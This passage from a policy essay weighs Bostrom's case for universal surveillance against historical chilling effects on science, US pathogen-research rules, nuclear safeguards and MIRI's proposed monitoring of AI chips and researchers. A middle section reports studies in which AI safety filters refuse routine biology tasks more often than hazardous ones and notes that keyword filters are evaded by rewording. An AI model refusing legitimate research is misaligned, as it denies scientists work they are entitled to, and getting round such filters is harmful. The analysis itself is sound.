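Evidence on what scientists actually did is weaker. By 2018, the number of junior researchers returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. It rose to five to six times that level by 2021, except in the life sciences, but those who left were still a very small share of the total. Xie and colleagues also note that applications to the National Science Foundation from Asian American scientists fell by 28 per cent between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17 per cent overall. However, seven of those nine years came before the initiative.

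Scientists can change course even when nobody threatens them with prison. In 2003 a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, a list of more than 250 NIH grants. Most were for studies of sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV, and a conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and withdrew none. Three years later Kempner surveyed the 162 researchers whose grants had come under attack, and 82 replied (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008).

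About half of the 82 who replied said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. About a quarter had changed the research itself. Seven per cent reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married couples instead of single people, and 17 per cent dropped studies or did not renew them. Four people changed careers, one by leaving the country and another by leaving academic research. Even if nobody who failed to reply had changed their research, the share would be about 12 per cent of the original 162.

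Nobody lost a grant or faced charges, so this case comes closest to testing what happens when critics merely single people out. It is not a pure test, because more than half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour and so had reason to worry about their next application. Kempner also had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list.

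Researchers who changed how they described their work could usually continue it, and all but eight of the respondents had applied to the NIH again. Respondents assumed that their critics had found them with a keyword search, so they hid the keywords; one scientist who studied sex workers now described them as "women at risk". Some thought this harmless, but others pointed out that it also made their work harder for colleagues to find.

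### Professors in the McCarthy years

In the early 1950s, congressional committees questioned American academics about communism, and some universities dismissed people for their politics. Robert Hutchins, who ran a foundation that defended civil liberties, claimed, "You don't have to fire many teachers to intimidate them all." His foundation paid the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens to find out whether he was right (Tiede, 2022, *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*).

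In spring 1955 interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges. About half were neither worried nor cautious. A third were worried but had not changed what they did, and a sixth were worried and had taken precautions, such as toning down their writing. Nobody had asked the same questions before the hearings began, so the survey could not show how much of this worry and caution was new. Two eminent reviewers of the resulting book, *The Academic Mind*, disagreed about whether it supported Hutchins.

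Later surveys found more fear and caution among academics than the 1955 survey did. New Geography's *The Scared Professors* reports that 9 per cent of Lazarsfeld's respondents had toned down their writing, against 35 per cent in a recent faculty survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era* reports that a third of social scientists surveyed by Neil Gross felt that their academic freedom was under threat, against a fifth in 1955. The samples differ, and frightened people may have been less frank with an interviewer in 1955. But if the comparison is even roughly right, students, colleagues and the public can make academics as cautious as a government investigation does.

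Lazarsfeld and Thielens also found that apprehension rose with the quality of the college but fell at the very best ones. They suggested that administrators there were more willing to protect their staff, an idea proposed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, whom Harvard had protected. If so, such protection could help limit the damage, but the study never measured how administrators behaved, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

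### Why unorthodox work is more exposed

In 1955, professors who were more willing to let communists teach were also more apprehensive. Lazarsfeld and Thielens used this "permissiveness" as a stand-in for left-wing opinions, which they felt they could not ask about directly. Fear was therefore greatest among professors whose views already stood out.

Scientists with unusual ideas have fewer people to speak up for them. When American officials suspended a group of tuberculosis grants in 2025, a patients' advocacy organisation counted the suspended grants and the American Society for Microbiology led a joint letter of protest. Someone working alone on an idea that most colleagues think is silly cannot expect such support. Colleagues may even side with the authorities. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys of American, British and Canadian academics in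 which between 9 and 25 per cent of academics and 43 per cent of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. Those questions were about political controversy, and colleagues might be more tolerant of a chemist with unusual ideas.

It is also harder to say in advance what unorthodox research is for. In the 1960s the biologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs with no medical purpose. One of those bacteria later supplied the enzyme that made it practical to copy DNA in large quantities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example closer to what is banned. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. An officer who saw only the early steps might have thought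 they were making a poison.

Software would probably have more trouble judging such work than a human officer would. Designers can train a detector on past examples of a crime, but nobody has yet made the weapons that Bostrom worries about. The designers would therefore have to rely partly on flagging behaviour that differs from normal laboratory practice, as the behaviour of unorthodox scientists does by definition.

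Suppose the software raises a false alarm in 1 laboratory session in 1,000 on average. The average would be the same if the rate were 1 in 100 for the one scientist in 50 whose methods are unusual and about 1 in 1,200 for everyone else. Over a project of 200 sessions, the unusual scientist would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a conventional one about 15 per cent. Even so, the designers could truthfully report an excellent overall error rate. They could prevent much of the harm by letting an officer who has cleared an unusual method once tell the software to ignore it from then on.

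### Rules that officials cannot publish

A careful scientist can stay within a ban only if she can find out what it forbids, which may be impossible for some technologies. In the story of easy nukes, a law that specified which arrangement of glass, metal and battery makes a bomb would also tell people how to build one. The government in that story therefore bans almost all nuclear physics, so that the ban doesn't reveal which part is dangerous. It could also keep the exact line secret and punish whoever crosses it, but then nobody could be sure what was allowed.

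Under the decision model, a scientist who values an experiment at $5,000, and would lose $500,000 if it turned out to be forbidden, runs it only if she thinks the chance that it is forbidden is below 1 per cent. When she doesn't know exactly what the ban covers, she has to choose experiments very different from the banned ones to be that sure.

How much lawful research chemists avoid out of caution depends on how many ways experiments can differ. Suppose they can vary three things, such as temperature, pressure and the amount of one ingredient, and the forbidden combinations form a ball in the middle of the range. If uncertainty makes chemists keep away by a distance equal to the ball's radius, they avoid a region with eight times the ball's volume, and seven-eighths of that region is lawful. With five things to vary, the region has 32 times the ball's volume. Real research is not spread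 evenly across the possible combinations, so these numbers only illustrate how a modest safety margin can exclude far more than the ban itself.

Officials could privately advise scientists on whether a particular project is safe, but each answer would reveal something about where the line is. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can narrow a range of possibilities by a factor of about 1,000, so a patient attacker, or several who compared notes, could find the line by asking about projects on either side of it. Officials could make their answers less informative by also turning down some harmless projects, but this would hurt the people who proposed them.

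American law on nuclear weapons has had this problem since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act restricts nearly all information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel until the government decides to release it. The government reads the law as covering even an idea that a private citizen has worked out without seeing any secret document, which is why such information is called "born secret".

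In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland tested the born-secret rule. He had used interviews and published sources to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print his account. Officials offered to help rewrite it without the secret parts. When the magazine refused, they persuaded a federal judge to block publication. By going to court, they confirmed that Morland had got something important right, which readers could not otherwise have known. After about six months a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

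Open nuclear physics continued under the rule. The government released much basic science soon after the war, and much of its reactor technology in the 1950s, so most physicists could tell that their work was allowed. Officials can often publish a list of permitted work without revealing exactly what is forbidden, as long as they leave a wide enough gap between the two. Researchers whose work falls in that gap still can't tell whether it is allowed.

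Cryptographers in the 1970s did research that lay close to what was banned. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) showed how two people could send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Until then, few people outside the National Security Agency had worked on the subject. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an agency employee writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' professional body that discussing such work at international meetings might break the export controls on weapons. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented two students' papers himself at a conference that autumn to shield the students from prosecution. At MIT, the inventors of another new cipher delayed mailing their paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida,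 a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

The agency could not easily say which results worried it, because that would have revealed which codes it could break. When IBM designed a standard cipher with the agency's advice, the designers also kept some of their reasons secret, which led outsiders to suspect a hidden weakness. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers published a powerful method of attack. An IBM designer later confirmed that his team had known about it in the 1970s and had strengthened the cipher against it.

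The chilling effect on cryptography was brief. Talks went ahead, papers came out some months late, and from the early 1980s the agency settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it papers before publication. The field grew into a large public discipline. But Hellman had tenure and the support of a university's lawyers, and the government could accept losing the argument because a good cipher in the wrong hands would not destroy a city. A government that believed one paper could kill billions of people would be much less likely to give way.

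### The American order on dangerous biology

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The NIH interpreted the order broadly. According to an agency statement reposted by OncoDaily in *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged did not. The NIH's deputy director told them to submit the full list for suspension. The agency also refused to consider exceptions and gave everyone it funded until 30 June to search their own work for anything it had missed.

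Some 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were studies of antibodies. The advocacy organisation Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the part of the order that covers resistance to drugs and vaccines. Microbiologists routinely give bacteria a resistance gene just to mark the ones they have altered, which may explain why so much ordinary work seemed to fall under that part of the order. The group also reports that the deputy director flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

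Stopping a grant is a direct prohibition, not a chilling effect. The permanent policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July is more likely to have a chilling effect. It replaces earlier lists of named pathogens with seven dangerous outcomes. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a "substantial risk" of one of these outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. If an outcome is only possible, an independent board must review the project first, which should take up to 90 days.

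Scientists must judge for themselves which description fits and confirm their answer in writing before they apply. The board may audit up to a quarter of all "no" answers each year. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research may lose existing grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years, even if the result was unexpected. Answering "maybe" is safer but requires a full risk assessment and a longer wait, so scientists whose projects are close to the line now face either a greater risk of penalties or more work and delay than those whose projects are far from it.

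Officials had a good reason for giving up the lists. A list of named pathogens is easy to follow but offers no protection against one that nobody has thought of, and that is the kind that worries Bostrom most. Rules based on outcomes cover new dangers but are harder to follow, because scientists often run experiments to find out what they cannot predict.

Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for more oversight, is uneasy about the policy. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could apply it in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the government intended to chill all research on infectious disease. She is judging motives, and nobody has yet measured how many scientists have changed their plans.

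The policy's text partly supports its defenders. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, it exempts purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, and it directs scientists to disregard outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Much will depend on the detailed guidance, which the policy says is due within 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The suspended projects cannot resume until that guidance is issued, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

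### AI filters that block biologists

Biologists who use AI models already work under automatic monitoring. AI companies screen requests for help with biological weapons, often with a separate filter that can block a question before the main model sees it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this screening works. The researchers wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a real hazard, and gave them to ten AI models in 16 set-ups.

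Depending on the set-up, the systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every set-up refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. One routine task asked for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, much as researchers do when they develop antivenom. One hazardous task asked how to produce a protein without naming it, and only someone who examined the attached file would discover it was a toxin. A filter that reacts to words will tend to stop the first and miss the second. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent.

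Kempner's respondents hid their work from a keyword search by changing a few words. A determined attacker can do the same, while an honest biologist who writes plainly about toxins is refused.

Wintermute and colleagues chose routine tasks that sound dangerous, so these figures do not mean that AI systems refuse to help with up to three-quarters of all biology. They accept that a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of the tasks. Outsiders cannot easily check the selection, because only two of the 107 tasks are public, for safety reasons.

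Individual complaints suggest which researchers are hindered. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes running into such safeguards while trying to design a vaccine for Lassa fever, after Nigeria's government had called for one. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complains that the system occasionally censors harmless requests and that small laboratories cannot get the business accounts that would give them wider access. These are anecdotes from annoyed users. A blocked question is also much less serious than a visit from the police, and researchers can usually turn to a textbook or another model.

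### What clear exemptions can restore

When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, a filter passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Patients could now ask about laboratory results and students about cell biology. But the filter still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists, whose work is closer to what the filter was meant to stop, gained little.

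Research much closer to what is banned can also survive, as it has under the select-agent rules. These rules exempt certain weakened strains, including one that farmers use to vaccinate livestock against anthrax, so scientists can study much of the anthrax bacterium's biology without registering. Such exemptions, together with generous funding, probably help explain why the number of papers rose. But a government is unlikely to give extra money to unorthodox research that its own advisers consider pointless.

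Officials can also loosen rules as people learn more about the risks. In 1976 the NIH imposed strict guidelines on experiments that join genes from different organisms, after scientists had called for a pause. The experiments proved safer than many had feared, and within about six years the NIH had exempted most routine ones. The biotechnology industry developed under these guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers every biological hazard but removes red tape for low-risk work. Officials would find it harder to experiment with looser rules for a technology that could end civilisation, but they could still relax the rules for neighbouring research that had caused no trouble.

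Bostrom's system might even make some existing restrictions unnecessary. Hensley's newcomers waited for months because the Army had to decide in advance whether it could trust them. If officials could see what each person did in the laboratory and stop any misuse at once, they might let people in sooner. Some scientists would prefer being monitored to waiting nine months. But officials would need software that can tell misuse from research, and the filters that Wintermute and colleagues tested could not do so reliably.

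Another approach is to check who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that includes questions AI models should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless questions, some close to dangerous topics, that they should answer for everybody. Verification lets an established virologist work without constant refusals. It helps less if the researcher is an amateur, or a scientist whose university thinks her idea is foolish, because an employer is the easiest thing to verify. Officials could inspect the project and the laboratory instead, which would be fairer to outsiders but slower and more expensive.

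## Watching materials and facilities instead of people

An inspector who visits a laboratory watches only the people who work there. According to the first premise of the argument, this would never be enough for some technologies, and the authorities would have to watch everyone, everywhere and continuously. The alternative is to watch a chokepoint, a scarce material, machine or service that the technology requires. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) supplied a slogan for this approach in *Surveil things, not people*. He starts from a worry much like Bostrom's, that one person's share of the world's resources might some day be enough to destroy the world.

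### What makes a good chokepoint

An input works well as a chokepoint if it meets four conditions. It is scarce, so few places make or hold it. It has no substitute. It is detectable, perhaps because it gives off radiation or because its sales leave invoices. And it has few other uses, so owning it is itself a reason to inspect.

| Condition | Weapons-grade nuclear material | Large clusters of AI chips | Glass, metal and a battery |
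|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to substitute | Yes | For now | Yes, in Bostrom's story |
| Detectable | Mostly | If the cluster is large | No |
| Little used otherwise | Yes | No | No |

Whether watching things differs from watching people depends largely on the last condition. A register of uranium centrifuge owners would list a few governments and companies, but a register of battery buyers would list almost everyone. Officials would have to look at what people did with their batteries to find the bomb-makers.

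Governments can sometimes create a chokepoint. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that they could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material into making them. Its inspectors begin with bookkeeping. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements and calculate

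material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If measurements were perfect and nothing was stolen, the accounts would show no plutonium missing. But real measurements have errors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 8 kilograms could go missing without standing out in the accounts.

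Inspectors therefore also seal containers and film them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the agency as one of their models for controlling AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They report that the agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. That is one camera for about every six million people, while Bostrom's system would need several for each person. If the average facility employed 1,000 people, the agency would be watching about 700,000 workers, fewer than one in 10,000 people worldwide.

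Accounts of declared material cannot reveal an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A country that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, makers of centrifuge parts and some nuclear fuel research, even research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work and interview the operators. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states had agreed to such inspections by June 2025.

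Nuclear monitoring expanded into research, but it spread along the supply chain and stopped well short of people's homes. A physicist with no connection to nuclear fuel has no more contact with the agency than any other member of the public.

Nuclear safeguards have a mixed record against governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which joined and then left. The record against everyone else is much better. Bostrom notes that, as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had a nuclear weapon. This matters for the first premise, because the case for watching everyone rests on the danger from individuals and small groups. Safeguards deserve only part of the credit, since making the material takes an industry and governments guard it for their own reasons, but none of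 this required watching every citizen.

### AI chips and data centres

Several recent proposals would apply the same method to artificial intelligence. The most detailed comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, forbids developing it until the danger has passed, which they expect could take decades. The ban is not meant to be permanent, but it has no end date.

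Companies create an AI model by *training* it, which means running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The draft would limit training by the number of calculations used. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times that upper limit.

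Inspectors can count chips more easily than calculations. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so the owner of a smaller cluster could not practically break the main rule. Few private individuals own that much hardware, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the limit is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so some academics would also be inspected.

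The chips are scarce. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but building one in secret would be hard. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

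Some checks reveal very little about the people who use the chips. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, unlike an inspector's visit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that nobody has to monitor each chip. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data, because training a model currently needs much faster connections than running one. Inspectors can already make simple visits, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous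 monitoring.

Other proposals are less drastic. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large training projects and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Actual policy is far behind these proposals. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports on a voluntary American agreement that covers audits, internal controls and board oversight.

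AI chips fail the fourth condition, since the same data centres that could train a dangerous model also run chatbots and help design drugs. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from the dangerous kind. One solution Scher has considered is software that scans everything users type and everything the models reply for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse. But this would extend the monitoring from the data centre to everyone who uses it remotely, and if people bring private questions and half-formed ideas to a chatbot, the scan would pick up much the same material as the cameras on Bostrom's tag.

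### Restrictions on research

Expertise is a scarce input too, and monitoring it means monitoring people. The MIRI draft includes such monitoring because limits on chips would not be enough. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so if that research continued, a cluster too small to inspect would eventually be able to train a dangerous model.

The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train it with chips scattered outside the monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A central body would classify each kind of work as prohibited or controlled (allowed under monitoring). Participating countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish anyone within their borders who conducted it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted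 as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. These measures would cover people who used to do restricted research and people doing legal work in "adjacent areas". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, including software that records what researchers do on their work computers, registration of research plans, review of results before publication, lie detectors and sting operations. Some researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher does not endorse every measure and says some may prove undesirable. A researcher subject to several of them would have about as little privacy at work as under Bostrom's system, though most of the monitoring would stop at the end of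 the working day.

Few people would be in this position. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. Even if officials monitored 80,000 people, that would be one in every 100,000 people worldwide.

The effect on those people could be large, however. The draft forbids methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities", and researchers often cannot tell whether a method will do that until they try it. Scher expects the threat of prison, social stigma and the loss of investment to reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, and calls this figure speculative. That reduction is the purpose of the ban, not a chilling effect, but stigma and vague rules usually also discourage some legal work. Researchers who study how to make AI safe work on the same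 systems, often with the same methods, so the rules are likely to make them nervous too. Because the draft makes progress in their field a condition for lifting the ban, frightening them away could prolong it.

Registration could reduce this fear. A researcher who describes an experiment in advance and gets approval has much less reason to worry about breaking the law by accident, and officials would be responsible if they misjudged the experiment. Scher thinks software could make the process quick. The draft also mentions a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills. Salaries give people a reason to stay away from weapons without making lawful research riskier.

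Scher warns that governments could misuse the stronger measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying them badly. In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that a world in which one to ten people control a superintelligence would be worse. That may be a good reason to accept the monitoring, but researchers would be just as cautious under it.

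Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Monitoring everything an AI system does raises fewer objections than monitoring a scientist, and it does not discourage anyone from thinking. But AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people. A secret project would need only chips, and it would have no disillusioned employee to report it.

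### When the chokepoint shrinks

In Bostrom's easy-nukes story, the materials are glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere, so there is no chokepoint. Enforcing a ban on them means searching homes and watching the occupants, so controlling the materials also requires controlling people.

A chokepoint can also start out narrow and disappear. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If training a dangerous model in a given time takes a cluster of *N* chips today, and methods improve by a factor *g* each year, it will take *N* / *g*ᵗ chips after *t* years. An ordinary home computer with the power of *c* chips will therefore be enough after

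*t* = log(*N* / *c*) / log(*g*)

years. MIRI says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so *c* is between a tenth and a third. The last column of the table supposes that restrictions on research slow progress to a factor of three per *decade*.

| H100s needed today | Years until a home computer is enough, at 3× a year | Years at 3× a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 35 to 46 |
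| 1,000 | 7.3 to 8.4 | 73 to 84 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 to 12.6 | 115 to 126 |

Nobody knows how many chips a dangerous model would need, but the number matters less than one might expect. Multiplying it by 100 adds only about four years at the faster rate. Slowing the research would add much more time, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on it even though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so in effect they propose closely monitoring thousands of researchers to avoid monitoring billions of computer users.

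The calculation assumes steady progress, which is unlikely. By one estimate, the "transformer" design behind most current language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, almost two years' progress at once. A similar leap could make a monitoring system obsolete with little warning. Scher also reports that about half of the innovations used in two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

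However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. A limit on chips would therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, which would help keep the limit effective. That could make even the last column too pessimistic, but a permanent ban has to hold for longer than 126 years.

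### What could stop the watch from widening

A permanent ban would have to end in universal monitoring only if the materials and facilities needed could keep shrinking, as technology improves, until they were commonplace, and if people still could not defend themselves against the banned technology by then.

Nuclear weapons do not meet the first of these conditions. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that older enrichment plants needed, so they are easier to hide. But a bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no improvement in centrifuges will change that. After eight decades of progress, inspectors still look for the same materials. AI has no known minimum requirement of this kind. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

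Defensive technology could break the second. In an essay that Scher and colleagues cite, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why the order of inventions matters. Nielsen calls simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin". Whether instructions qualify depends partly on which defences already exist. Long-range missiles, for example, are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first.

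Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The clearest example would be an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though Nielsen considers this implausible. Self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings are more worrying. Nielsen thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the research that leads to it. Scher and colleagues believe that advanced AI would almost certainly produce at least one weapon that is too dangerous and too hard to defend against, and that even where defence can eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while.

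Some technology optimists respond that faster progress would shorten these dangerous periods. If a weapon would otherwise arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 30, the world is exposed for 20 years. If everything happens twice as fast, they arrive in years 5 and 15, and the exposure lasts 10 years. The arithmetic is correct, but discovering the antidote sooner does not make factories build and distribute it twice as fast. And if no antidote exists, faster progress only makes the weapon arrive earlier.

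A better argument for leaving research alone is that a ban may mainly hold back the people who obey it. Lasers can enrich uranium cheaply, for use in power stations or bombs. If the international community banned laser enrichment, energy companies would obey, but a government that wanted a bomb might not. The ban would then delay the peaceful use more than the dangerous one.

### Do the worst cases require universal monitoring?

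Critics of Bostrom's proposal often point out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, that fewer still have the skill and equipment, and that some who threaten mass violence want something a government could negotiate over. These are good reasons to doubt that universal monitoring is urgent, but they assume that skill and equipment remain scarce. If one in a thousand of Bostrom's 8,000 undeterrable people could make the weapon, the police would have to find eight people, but in the easy-nukes story all 8,000 could make it.

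The critics would also rather have several imperfect defences than depend on one system. Suppose background checks, controls on materials and ordinary police work would each stop 90 per cent of attackers, and their failures were independent. Together they would stop 99.9 per cent. If all 8,000 tried, eight would get past these defences, while 80 would get past a universal monitor that stopped 99 per cent. The layered defence would be a great success against a weapon that destroys one city block, but if the weapon kills billions, eight failures are as fatal as 80. Layers are therefore the better choice for most dangers, but neither system in this example is good enough for the very worst.

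Universal monitoring also creates risks. People who trusted it might neglect vaccines and emergency plans, and would be badly prepared if it failed. Anyone who wanted to do enormous harm would have a reason to seek a job in the monitoring system. In Bostrom's design, software and human overseers check the officers, which reduces the risk from insiders but not the risk of being unprepared.

Ćirković is sometimes grouped with these critics, but presents the proposals to map future technologies and reduce the number of radicalised people as additions to Bostrom's framework. The map suggests another reply to the first premise. Ćirković argues that engineers develop every technology through a long series of tests and improvements, each building on earlier ones. If so, a dangerous technology would pass through laboratories that officials could watch long before anyone could make it in a kitchen.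 Watching those laboratories would help prevent the first weapon, but not copies of it, since people who copy it can follow instructions and skip the tests.

Bostrom argues that all such proposals give "partial protection against a limited set" of possible dangers. He recommends several of them, including background checks for some laboratory staff, but does not think that together they would provide the general protection he expects from universal monitoring.

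This is correct but incomplete, and it makes the first premise much narrower. Governments have kept individuals from getting nuclear weapons by watching materials. For advanced AI, the most detailed draft available calls for inspections of data centres and a small group of researchers, and rules out monitoring home computers. Universal monitoring is necessary only for a weapon that people can make from common things, that defences cannot weaken and that nobody can keep secret. Such a weapon may be possible, but nobody has yet found one.

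Whether governments can safely wait until somebody finds a way around a chokepoint depends on how much warning they would get. Inspectors who watch a chokepoint are well placed to notice if it shrinks gradually. Under the MIRI draft, they would test models trained with permission, partly to learn whether the same number of calculations was producing more capable AI. Governments could then lower the limits in small steps and would have some years to argue about whether to go further. They would get no such warning of a discovery made in secret, or of one that worked with ordinary equipment from the start.

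## Detectors that reveal only violations

Watching a chokepoint still means examining somebody's work. A DNA company has to check its customers' orders, and an arms inspector what is inside a warhead. How much this discourages lawful work depends partly on what the examiner learns about people who have broken no rule.

In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the example of a bag that might contain a bomb. A police officer who opens the bag sees everything in it, while an officer with a perfectly accurate sniffer dog learns only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also hear for themselves whether the dog barked. Real dogs make mistakes, and each false bark leads the officer to search an innocent person's belongings, so a more accurate detector also protects privacy better.

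### Structured transparency and provable benefit

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, gave the general idea its name. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. They divide the task into five parts:

- *Input privacy.* People who process the information cannot read it, just as a postal worker cannot read a sealed letter.
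- *Output privacy.* People who receive the result cannot work backwards from it to the information that went in.
- *Input verification.* The recipient can check that the information came from a genuine source, as a signature allows.
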